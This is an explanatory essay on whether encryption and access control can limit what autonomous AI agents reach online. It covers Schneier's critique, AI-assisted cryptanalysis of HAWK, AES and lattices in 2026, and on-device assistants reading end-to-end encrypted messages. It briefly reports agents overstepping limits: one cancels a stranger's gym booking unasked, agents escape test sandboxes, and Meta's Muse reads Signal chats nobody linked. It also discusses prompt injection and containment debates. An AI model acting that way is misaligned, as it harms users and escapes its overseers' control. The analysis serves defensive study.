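# Whether encryption and access control can limit what autonomous AI agents reach online

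## How access to online data is limited, and the claim about agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, websites and other services, with little human direction. An agent asked to book a trip may read its owner's mailbox, compare flights, log in to an airline and pay with a stored card. Trading bots and scheduled scripts have acted on the internet for decades, but Tang and Saadé (2026) argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that agents differ in how little their designers fix in advance. In their account, an observer could list most of what a trading bot might do, whereas an agent chooses its tools and intermediate steps as it goes. An agent's instructions are therefore a poor guide to what it will do, which is one reason to look for limits that work from outside the agent.

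Encryption and access control already limit who can reach data online. *Encryption* scrambles data so that only a holder of the right key can read it. *Access control* consists of authentication (checking who or what is making a request), authorization (deciding what an authenticated party may read or do) and the software that enforces the results. Engineers built these barriers against people and ordinary programs, but they also apply to AI agents, because an agent requests data from a remote database the same way other software does. Some researchers have concluded that such barriers could limit what agents do, however capable the agents become. Their claim concerns an agent's *reach*, meaning all the data it can read and all the services it can use, directly or through other systems and people.

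### One request and its four requirements

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent what a certain customer bought last year. The answer is in a record on the company's server, and the agent's software sends a request for it. Retrieving the record requires a network route, an accepted identity, permission and, if the server stores the record in encrypted form, a key.

An agent first needs a network route to the company's server, since a password is useless without one. The machine on which the agent runs may have no network connection, or it may send all its traffic through a filter with an *allowlist*, a list of permitted destinations, that blocks requests to any server not on the list. The company can also close the route from its side by keeping the server on an internal network. There is usually more than one barrier. The security technologist Bruce Schneier compares the networks of the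 past to a fortress and modern ones to a city with many different boundaries inside it, so a request that has passed the outer boundary may still have several more to pass.

Next the agent presents a *credential*, which is anything that proves identity or permission to a computer, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a login token (a string of characters that a service issues after a successful login, so that software need not send the password every time). The server checks the credential to establish who or what is making the request, a step called authentication. Usually this identifies only the account. Tang and Saadé describe identity on today's internet as largely account-centric, with service operators attributing actions through logs tied to credentials, network addresses and sessions. An agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions. If it uses the manager's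 token, the server treats its requests as the manager's.

Authorization is a separate check of whether an account may read a particular record. A service can verify users' identities correctly and still omit this check. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recounts a case that ABC Australia reported in August 2026, in which a consumer's agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation although nobody had asked it to. The request went through because the booking service had no authorization check on cancelling other people's reservations, and stronger identity verification would not have prevented it.

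Data can be encrypted in transit and in storage, which protects it against different people. *Encryption in transit* stops eavesdroppers from reading a message as it travels between the agent's machine and the server. The agent can still read the message because its machine is one of the two ends. *Encryption in storage* stops anyone without the key from reading the server's disk or a stolen copy of it. Commonly, the server keeps the key and decrypts the record for every request that has passed authentication and authorization, so the agent never handles a key. The agent needs a key when the server has none to use. Under *end-to-end encryption*, for example, only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys, not the company that carries the message.

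A real task can require several permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review the draft and sends the result to a recipient outside the organisation. The assistant needs separate permissions to read the records, to process them on a hosted service (which discloses their contents to that service), to share the draft with the reviewing agent and to release the final report. Permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Zhou and Zhang use *authority* for everything a party may access and bring about, *grant* for the part of a user's authority that an agent receives for a task under stated conditions, and *delegation* for handing it over. They also warn against confusing the tools an agent can invoke with the actions it is allowed to take, as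 in the gym case.

### Three situations in which barriers do different work

How much these barriers accomplish depends on whose access the agent holds and whose purposes it serves.

In the simplest case, an agent uses its owner's access as the owner asked, and the owner has deliberately supplied everything the request needs. Coding agents often work this way. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, they run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Barriers still keep the agent out of accounts that its owner cannot open, but they do not stop it from using the owner's own access, and they are not meant to.

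An agent may also go beyond its task with no outsider involved, as the one at the gym did. Its credentials are genuine, so the danger lies in any access it holds beyond what its task needs. Engineers address this with *least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. If an agent's credential opens only one customer's record, it cannot read the others, as it could with the sales manager's login. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic reports that safeguards and training have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with capabilities and access. Access limits reduce the possible damage, so they are most valuable when training fails.

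An agent run by an attacker starts with no legitimate access to its target. It faces the same barriers as a human intruder and will probably look for a stolen credential, a flaw in the server's software or an unguarded route. Encryption hardly limits an agent acting for a user who already has access, but an attacker who intercepts traffic or copies the disk needs the key to read the data.

Some cases can be hard to classify. In a *prompt injection*, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow that person's instructions. The agent then serves the attacker's purposes while using its owner's credentials. A server that checks only credentials cannot detect this, so in assessing barriers, such an agent belongs with agents that exceed their task, even though an attacker is behind its actions. The US standards agency, NIST, instead classifies risks by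 their origin. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which sought evidence on how to secure agent systems, separates the risks of hostile data (including prompt injection), insecure models (such as those trained on poisoned data), and models that take harmful actions without any hostile input. That division is useful for repairing a model, but for guarding a database it is more useful to ask what access the agent already has.

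### The claim and its conditions

To use data or a service, an agent needs a route to it, an accepted identity, permission and sometimes a key. The agent may hold these itself or work through a system or person that does. The people who own data and run services can withhold at least one of these requirements for anything they want to protect. Protecting data and services therefore limits what an agent can do, because it cannot use what they have protected.

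Part of the argument's appeal is that it makes no assumption about the agent's goals or honesty. Its opening premise is also close to true by definition. The weight falls on the premise that people can withhold access, and would, and on the last step, from "cannot use protected data" to "is bounded in what it can do". For the argument to limit agents in practice, seven conditions have to hold:

1. The ciphers hold, and so does the software that enforces access.
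2. Nobody who is entitled to the data opens it to the agent.
3. Whoever runs the agent gives it narrow credentials and narrow network limits, and software enforces both.
4. Permissions that people grant separately do not add up to more than anyone intended.
5. Online services can tell agents from people.
6. Closing access pays for the data's owner, and getting past the barrier does not pay for the agent's operator.
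7. The agent needs the protected data to do whatever the barrier is there to prevent.

If one condition fails, the claim can still hold in some settings. Telling agents from people matters to a shop or news site that admits human visitors but wants to refuse software, and it has become more pressing since personal agents spread in 2026. It matters much less to a hospital database that is closed to all strangers, human or software. Narrow credentials restrain an agent only if its owner wants it restrained, so they do nothing about an attacker's agent. The condition that agents need protected data differs from the others, because where it fails, the barrier still works but is irrelevant.

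### Who has argued for it

The fullest early version of the claim is in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), which Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote for the Foresight Institute in California. They argue that even if the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that exceeds human level in all intellectual tasks, were confined to an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build such systems would still spread, and somebody would build another and release it. The only limits would then be the mechanisms by which other systems hold interactions to agreed rules, and those mechanisms are only as secure as the computers they run on. They conclude that a world safe against AGI would already have to be safe against cyberattack.

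As a remedy, they propose capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s and lets a program act on a resource only if it holds an unforgeable token that serves as permission. They add *formal verification*, which is mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. Their best example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has such a proof and withstood a full-scale trial attack. They write that, to the degree that a system is formally secure, its security is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker". This is because a proof covers every possible input, including those that only a superhuman attacker would think of.

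Peterson and colleagues acknowledge several ways their approach could fail. They consider the foundations of today's multi-trillion-dollar software economy impossible to secure, and they doubt that a secure mechanism would be widely adopted if it cost even 3% more than an insecure one. Chips may contain deliberate trap doors that no proof about software can detect. They find it implausible that an AGI could persuade its handlers to release it, but they can't rule it out. They also treat limiting what an agent may do as only one of six techniques, along with choosing the agent, inspecting its internals, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the effects. Their claim is therefore weaker than the bare argument above, because they hold that safety requires both secure infrastructure and other measures built on it.

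Later versions rely more on proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a self-described manifesto, starts from the observation that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. It calls for safety in the physical, digital and social infrastructure around AGIs as well as in the AGIs themselves. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that proofs might hold against attacks nobody has imagined. Its example is an online service that adds positive numbers, with a proof that it returns only positive numbers. An attacker who could inject and run their own code could make the service return zero. The proof rules out zero, so it also rules out the injection, even though it lists no attacks. The same reasoning works for any specification that forbids at least one behaviour the attacker's code could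 produce.

The essay warns that proof protects only if the specification rules out the behaviour people fear, which is far from certain for access control. If a server's specification says that valid tokens open records, a server proven to meet it would still hand over the record to anyone with a valid token, even a stolen one. One reply in a forum discussion, *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, raises a separate concern about coverage. It argues that hardening has to be very close to perfect before it helps much, because a capable AI with internet access will attack whatever nobody has hardened yet.

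A less mathematical form of the claim became common in 2026, after agents at AI companies broke out of the environments that were meant to hold them. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green, a professor of cryptography, describes two camps. Many information-security specialists think the companies just need better infrastructure, since engineers know how to build a sandbox (a sealed environment for running software) that works. Many alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the right aims, reply that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent. Green agrees with the security specialists that the companies have done containment so badly that nobody can yet tell whether it would work. But he doubts that it would be enough, because useful agents need information from outside. A sandbox only determines which channel that traffic passes through, and somebody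 still has to monitor the channel.

### Schneier's objection

The objection to relying on encryption predates these agents. Schneier (2010) argues in *The Failure of Cryptography to Secure Modern Networks* that cryptography is ill-suited to most network security problems, including theft of card numbers, identity theft, viruses and network break-ins. Cryptography developed as a way to protect messages in transit. Two parties to a call can create a key when the call begins and destroy it when the call ends, but a key for stored data must last as long as the data does. Keeping that key safe becomes as important as keeping the data safe was before. Encrypting stored data therefore doesn't reduce the number of secrets people must protect, although the keys are smaller than the data.

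That was tolerable while people memorized the keys. But computers are the main users of data on the internet, so the keys have to be stored on the same machine as the data, or at least on the same network. Schneier's example is a shop's database of card numbers, which the website queries millions of times a day. If the shop encrypted it, the website would need the key, and anyone who took over the website would have it too. He concludes that the security comes from good access control on the website and the database, not from encrypting the data. The blog post *memes in infosec I* (2010) quotes an interview in which he said more bluntly that encryption in transit stops an eavesdropper on the line, but a thief who wants financial data will hack the server that holds it.

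Encryption favours the defender because each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try (an *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values) but adds almost no work for the defender. Computer security has no comparable advantage for defenders. It is a fast arms race in which either side can gain the upper hand overnight. Attackers therefore target the computer rather than the cipher. When the FBI wanted the encrypted email of a suspected Mafia boss, it recorded the keystrokes on his computer. According to the cryptographer Matt Blaze, such attacks exploit the assumption that the user directly controls the machine running the cryptographic software.

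This only partly weakens the claim about agents, because Schneier criticizes encryption and still treats access control as what protects the data. But the claim can't rest on the certainty of mathematics. For most online data, saying that an agent "has no key" means that login systems, permission settings and server software keep it out, and all of these have bugs. Peterson and colleagues would agree, but they don't think software has to stay fragile. Schneier treats the arms race as unavoidable, while they think proof could end it for whatever software people manage to verify.

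Schneier revisited the essay in June 2026 in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*. He writes that cryptography is still necessary for security but still not sufficient, because someone has to write it into software, run it on hardware, connect it to a network and operate it, and each step adds weaknesses. He thinks AI is changing the security of everything around cryptography but not advancing cryptography itself. AI systems already find software flaws and write programs to exploit them with what he calls superhuman ability. He expects them to become similarly good at writing repairs, and thinks it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

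## Whether AI can break the ciphers or the software that enforces access

Encryption and access control limit agents only while the ciphers and the software that enforces access remain unbroken. A mathematical shortcut that breaks a cipher works against everyone who uses that cipher. Software usually fails because of a mistake in one program, which its makers can fix without changing the mathematics. By the end of July 2026, it was necessary to revise Schneier's June judgement that AI was changing the security of everything around cryptography but not advancing cryptography itself.

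### Guessing a key and finding a shortcut

The most widely used cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001. It is *symmetric*, meaning that sender and recipient share one key. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, almost 800 times the age of the universe. On average, it would find the right key in half that time. A million such machines would need about ten million years to try every key.

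When software picks a key at random, every key is equally likely, so even the most capable AI agent can't guess it better than a simple script can. To do better, the agent would have to find a regularity in how the cipher mixes key and message that rules out huge numbers of keys at a time. Cryptanalysts look for such regularities, and nobody has proved that AES or any other cipher in everyday use is free of them. Confidence in a cipher therefore rests on how many skilled people have tried to break it and failed, and AI matters because it can greatly increase the number of skilled attempts.

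Some encryption methods are more vulnerable to this than others. Green, the cryptographer who doubts that sandboxes are enough, explains why on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. A symmetric cipher only has to be fast to apply and hard to reverse without the key, so its designers can combine many complicated operations.

A public-key method is harder to design because it must let anyone encrypt a message to a recipient, or check the recipient's signature, while only the recipient can decrypt or sign. This requires a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret. Such a calculation depends on orderly mathematical structure, which is also what an attacker needs. People have found only a handful of suitable problems: factoring large numbers (the basis of the RSA method), discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, and problems about lattices and error-correcting codes. Green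 thinks too few people have studied even the older ones for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

When a browser connects to a website, a public-key signature shows that the site is genuine, a public-key exchange gives the two sides a shared key, and a symmetric cipher such as AES uses that key to encrypt the data. Anyone who can break the exchange obtains the key and can read the data, however strong the cipher is. An attacker who can forge signatures can pose as the website, or make the signed tokens that many services accept as proof of login. Access control therefore depends on public-key cryptography even where nothing needs to be kept secret.

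### The attacks of July 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a weakened form of AES. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, which would break RSA and elliptic-curve methods if they were large enough. It had survived two rounds of expert review. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates that NIST moved in May 2026 to the third round of its search for additional signature standards.

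A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. To forge HAWK signatures, an attacker has to recover a hidden transformation between two lattices. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, and Mythos found one.

The attack still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves the exponent, which reduces the number of steps to about its square root. For the HAWK-256 key size, the estimated number of steps fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A computer that needed a thousand years by the old estimate would need about eight minutes by the new one. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server.

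But HAWK-256 is a weak size that the designers supplied as a target for attacks. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the sizes they proposed for real use, are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the old security margin but sacrificed the efficiency that HAWK was designed to offer. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the vendor newsletter qtonicquantum. They had known of the attack since June, so they had more than those 17 hours to consider the decision.

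The AES result is less important, though it sounds more alarming. AES scrambles its input in repeated rounds, ten of them for a 128-bit key, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to judge how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos improved an attack on seven rounds. The earlier attack built a large table and, at one stage, looked up each of 256 possible values in it. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is right, so the attacker can skip that guess, although the fingerprint itself takes longer to compute. Anthropic estimates that this and some further savings make the attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how running time is measured.

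Nobody could carry out this attack. The attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ inputs of the attacker's choosing under the secret key, which alone would take more than a million years at 10¹⁸ inputs a second. The attack also targets a version of AES that nobody uses.

Anthropic also reported early results on two other symmetric ciphers, LEA (designed for low-power devices) and Serpent.

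| Target | What Mythos attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | A challenge size, weaker than those proposed for use | About 2⁶⁴ steps | About 2³⁸ steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen inputs | Same inputs, 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of inputs and 2⁸⁶ work | Under 2³⁰ inputs, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of inputs and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical, details unpublished |

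The LEA attack is in one respect the most striking of the four, because it turns an impossible calculation into a short one. But it applies only to a version of the cipher with eleven fewer rounds than the real one.

### How much the July results prove

Researchers had attacked candidate schemes before. During an earlier NIST competition, they completely broke one called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. The July attacks were new in how little money and expertise they required. Each of the two main results cost roughly $100,000 in computing charges. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours, and its supervisor, who had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, mostly gave advice on project management. Mythos at first declined to attempt an attack on AES, on the ground that there was nothing left to find in the most-studied cipher in existence, but it went ahead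 after a few prompts telling it to aim higher. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* notes that a separate team attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the ability is not confined to one company.

Green considers the HAWK attack very meaningful and the AES attack a small increment on work from 2013. He points out that the HAWK attack used no new mathematics and instead applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. This is reassuring about AES, because experts have attacked it for 25 years and breaking it would probably take a new idea, but worrying about everything they have examined less. Anthropic expects that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain weaknesses that language models will soon find.

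Reports of successful attacks don't show how often models fail. If a model attacked fifty schemes and found weaknesses in four, the other 46 results would reassure defenders only if somebody reported them. CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic assembled with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, could help. It lets others test language models against a fixed set of ciphers and record which ones resist attack as well as which are broken.

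Mythos also found the AES attack faster than people could check it. It needed about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence that the attack was correct. Green calls this verifiability problem the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. The problem slows researchers more than it would slow an attacker, who can test an attack that works on real keys by seeing whether it recovers the key. Once someone has turned such an attack into a program, an agent can use it without any mathematical talent.

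### The lattice papers and the RSA rumour

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released its next results in four papers about methods that are already standards. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that one paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM, which lets two parties establish a shared key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both methods are NIST's main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves.

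ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on variants of a problem called learning with errors. Somebody picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many equations about it, each slightly wrong on purpose. School algebra would recover the secret if the equations were exact, but the errors make the known methods hopelessly slow as the list grows. In the *unstructured* form, all the coefficients are random, so the public table that holds them is very large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a *structured* form, in which the table consists of a few square blocks, each determined by a single row of 256 numbers. This makes keys small and computation fast, but it also adds regularity that an attacker might exploit.

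The new algorithm exploits it in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. It may still be slower at every size people use. In an invented example, an old method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, and a new one needs 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³. The new method needs far fewer steps at *n* = 4,096 (2¹⁷²⁸ against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶) but far more at *n* = 256 (2⁵¹² against 2²⁵⁶).

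The real algorithm is in a similar position. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, assessed the papers before publication. The group found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as the number of quantum bits the attack would need. Either figure is far beyond any machine anyone could build, since the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

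The way the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards scale also protects them. They gain strength by adding blocks and keep the block size at 256, where the new algorithm is weak. If designers strengthened a structured scheme by enlarging its blocks instead, its security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than they had thought. According to IT-Administrator, the review group still expects somebody to refine the attack soon, and it is unclear whether that will make real systems easier to break.

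Anthropic said the result was limited evidence that structured lattices may have further weaknesses. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes some of this work as showing how a solution to one lattice problem would help to solve another. Such proofs can be reassuring because, if breaking a scheme would also solve a problem that has gone unsolved for decades, the scheme is at least as hard to break as that problem is to solve. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured.

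Other AI-assisted work suggests the same. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents an algorithm that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found in conversation with a single researcher. The problem is closely related to learning with errors, and an algorithm that could solve it from few enough quantum samples would break the encryption. This one needs more samples than anyone knows how to extract from an encrypted message, so its author says explicitly that it is not an attack on standard learning with errors. IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on a result by OpenAI, need no quantum computer and run slightly faster than exponential time. Such improvements would matter sooner than faster quantum algorithms because they would work on computers that already exist.

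Before the papers appeared, many people expected something far worse, but the papers had nothing to do with RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces the scare to a blog comment of 24 November, in which Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, mentioned rumours that AI companies had found a fast way to factor large numbers. He later struck it out. Four days after the comment appeared, an app developer posted that a laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

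Publicly reported factoring results are much more modest. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that in September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number in about 10 days on thousands of powerful chips. The standard formula for the number field sieve, the method behind earlier factoring records, implies that a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work, so the same chips would need about a billion years.

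On 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies did not name the cryptography and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the warnings came from unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. He also reports that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a very common elliptic curve, the day after the statement. If he is right, AI has found more than the published attacks show, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

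### Whether public-key encryption could fall altogether

Some people conclude, more radically, that AI may eventually defeat every public-key method. Computer scientists call the resulting world *Minicrypt*, a term from Russell Impagliazzo's classification that Green mentions in passing. In Minicrypt, some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but none has the secret shortcut for reversing it that public-key encryption needs. No known theorem rules out that our world is Minicrypt.

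The reason to worry is that public-key encryption has so few mathematical problems to rely on. A large quantum computer would break encryption based on factoring and elliptic curves. Experts have now lost some of their confidence in structured lattices, and Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, was quoted in The Straits Times as seeing "no obvious replacement" for lattices if they proved insecure. Code-based methods would remain, but they too have had little scrutiny. Any mathematical structure regular enough to hide a way to reverse the encryption may also be regular enough for a sufficiently patient attacker to find it.

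However, the problems that remain unbroken come from different parts of mathematics, and attacks on one have so far rarely worked on another. The HAWK attack did not work even on other lattice schemes. November's papers also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which designers could fall back on if they accepted larger keys. The published evidence suggests that the remaining problems are unlikely to all be broken, though the argument that they could be is too strong to dismiss.

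Symmetric ciphers would survive it, and so would hash functions, which reduce any input to a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse. Hash functions are enough to build signatures, and NIST has already standardized one such scheme. Most designers preferred lattices because hash-based signatures are large and cumbersome, but these signatures would still let websites prove their identity and companies sign their updates. The Block quotes the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake, who thinks the November papers vindicate the cryptocurrencies that had planned to use only hashes. Encrypted disks would stay locked, and users could still log in with a secret agreed beforehand.

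If AI broke public-key cryptography, two strangers could no longer agree on a secret key while others listen. Every pair would need a key delivered some other way, and 1,000 parties form 499,500 pairs. The practical alternative is an intermediary that shares a separate key with each party, which requires only 1,000 keys. But the intermediary could then read everything, and an agent that got into it would reach everyone's traffic at once. The change would immediately affect shops, banks and anyone else who deals with strangers online, but would have little effect on a hospital that encrypts its own records with its own keys.

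Techniques for computing on data without decrypting it are also at risk, because they depend heavily on lattices. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, responded to the papers by asking for versions of these techniques based on other mathematics, at least as a backup.

### How AI strengthens cryptography

Many cryptographers see the year's attacks as good news. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the review group, told NPR that only attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models would make people trust it more. Green thinks the timing is nearly ideal, because the world is only now choosing its successors to RSA and can still drop a weak candidate such as HAWK, which was broken before anyone depended on it.

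Defenders can also repair a symmetric cipher without much extra computation. AES with a 256-bit key runs for 14 rounds instead of the ten used with a 128-bit key, which takes about 40% more work and squares the number of possible keys. For public-key methods, the review group recommends hybrids, which combine schemes from different branches of mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also recommends building systems so that their owners can replace a failed scheme quickly. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, makes the general point that cryptography is designed around the possibility that it will become obsolete.

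Replacing a cipher protects only what people encrypt afterwards, not copies that someone else already holds. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material in the hope of reading it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Replacement is also slow. The US government's deadlines for its most important systems are the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for signatures, with most of the rest to follow by 2035, according to MeriTalk. A medical record or a diplomatic cable can stay sensitive well beyond those dates, so its secrecy depends on what AI will be able to break in twenty or thirty years, which nobody can predict with confidence.

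### Flaws in the software

Attackers can still take the easier route that Schneier described and attack the software instead of the cipher. A practitioner quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says attackers very rarely target even bad cryptography.

A single software mistake can make encryption easy to break even when the cipher is sound. In 2008 developers discovered that a change to the cryptographic library in Debian, a version of Linux, had crippled its random number generator. Users believed their keys were practically impossible to guess, but the library could produce only 32,768 different keys of any given type and size, and an attacker could try them all in an afternoon.

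AI systems are now very good at finding mistakes in software. Anthropic says Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers pointed it at, including several major cryptographic libraries, whose programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly. Anthropic sells the model, but others have also found serious flaws with AI. The Straits Times credits AI with recently exposing serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites.

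A flaw in the software that enforces access can extend an agent's reach more than a broken cipher can. A server that decrypts records for anyone who passes its checks will also decrypt them for an agent that uses a bug to bypass those checks. The bug may be in the login page, the code that checks an account's permissions, or the operating system that runs both. Looking for such bugs now takes much less skilled human time.

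A single bug seldom gives an intruder access to a whole organisation, however. The intruder usually has to get from a first foothold through several machines and accounts before reaching anything valuable. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, uses a simulated network attack of 32 steps to measure whether agents can do this. An agent that succeeded at each step 90% of the time, independently, would complete all 32 in about 3% of its attempts. At 98% a step, it would complete them in about 52%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this calculation is too simple, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing the whole attack.

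A simulated network must contain a route to the goal, or no one could pass the test, but a real network may have no route that the agent can find. Real networks also have staff who may notice an intrusion and lock the accounts involved. Completing a simulated attack therefore shows that an agent can carry out a long operation when a route exists, but its success rate does not measure its chance of robbing a particular bank. Failure in a simulation also proves little about safety, because agents have already broken out of their developers' test environments in 2026.

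Defenders reply that the same models find flaws for them too. They also own the source code and can search it before release, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. If software contained a fixed number of flaws and everyone installed repairs immediately, AI would probably favour defence in the long run. Formal verification, the remedy that Peterson and colleagues proposed, should also take less work as models get better at writing proofs. However, Green notes that experts often still have to check what a proof states.

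Flaws that language models find still have to be fixed, and Anthropic describes a security community that already struggles to sort, confirm and repair them. Attackers can also use a published repair to locate the flaw, so customers who delay installing it can end up worse off than before. Some customers cannot install it at all, because their equipment is too old or its maker has gone out of business. Systems that can't be fixed immediately are protected only by the network around them and the people watching it. CBS News reports that the NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor such systems.

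## Why encrypted data becomes readable when an agent works with it

Even unbreakable encryption stops keeping data from an agent once someone who can decrypt the data shows it to the agent. People do this when they ask an assistant to answer messages or arrange meetings, because the assistant has to read their data to help. End-to-end encryption is a good test of how much this matters, since it is meant to prevent even the company that carries the messages from reading them.

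### One message from sender to recipient

Suppose Ana writes to Ben on Signal, a messaging app. Her phone encrypts the message. Signal's server receives only the encrypted version and passes it to Ben's phone, which holds the secret key and decrypts it. The message is then readable on the screen when Ben opens the chat, and it may appear in a notification. The app also keeps a copy in the phone's storage. It can encrypt that copy too, but the key is then on the same phone.

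*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that the encryption prevents anyone but the sender and the intended recipients from learning anything about a message's content, even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. The guarantee doesn't cover who writes to whom, or when. It also ends at delivery, as Green stresses in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (Cryptography Engineering, January 2025). If Ben takes a screenshot or copies the text to a public website, the encryption has still worked as designed.

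An assistant on Ben's phone can read the message wherever the phone holds it. It can capture the screen and convert the image to text, read notifications, or open stored files. It can also use the accessibility interface, which gives screen readers for blind people the text of other apps. International Business Times' *Signal Blocks Screenshots by Default to Stop Siri and Gemini AI Agents* recounts a Reuters investigation of November 2026 into Meta's agent Muse. The investigation found that Muse had read Signal messages through screenshots and accessibility tools on Macs, and through notifications on Android phones. Meta provides a "Connector" tool for linking apps to Muse, but Muse read Signal chats that nobody had linked. One Meta employee found out when Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister.

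If the assistant runs on a company's servers, Ben's phone sends the text to those servers. The phone encrypts the text again for that trip, but the server is one end of this connection, so it decrypts what it receives. The company's software can then read the message, and so can any employee or intruder with enough access to the server. Sending only a summary would still break the guarantee, which also covers anything derived from the content.

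| Where Ana's message is | No assistant | Assistant runs on Ben's phone | Assistant runs on a company's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's phone | Readable by Ana | Readable by Ana | Readable by Ana |
| Signal's server | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Ben's phone | Readable by Ben | Readable by Ben and the assistant | Readable by Ben and the assistant |
| AI company's server | Absent | Absent | Readable by the company's software |

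Signal's server holds the same encrypted message in all three cases, so neither Ana nor Signal can tell from the encryption whether an agent has read it.

### Whittaker's argument about operating systems

Meredith Whittaker, the foundation's president, argues that agents built into operating systems undermine encrypted messaging altogether. Her usual example, which she gave in Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?*, is an agent that arranges a birthday party. The agent needs the user's contacts to identify the guests, a calendar to find a date, a browser and a credit card to book the restaurant, and the messaging app to reach the guests.

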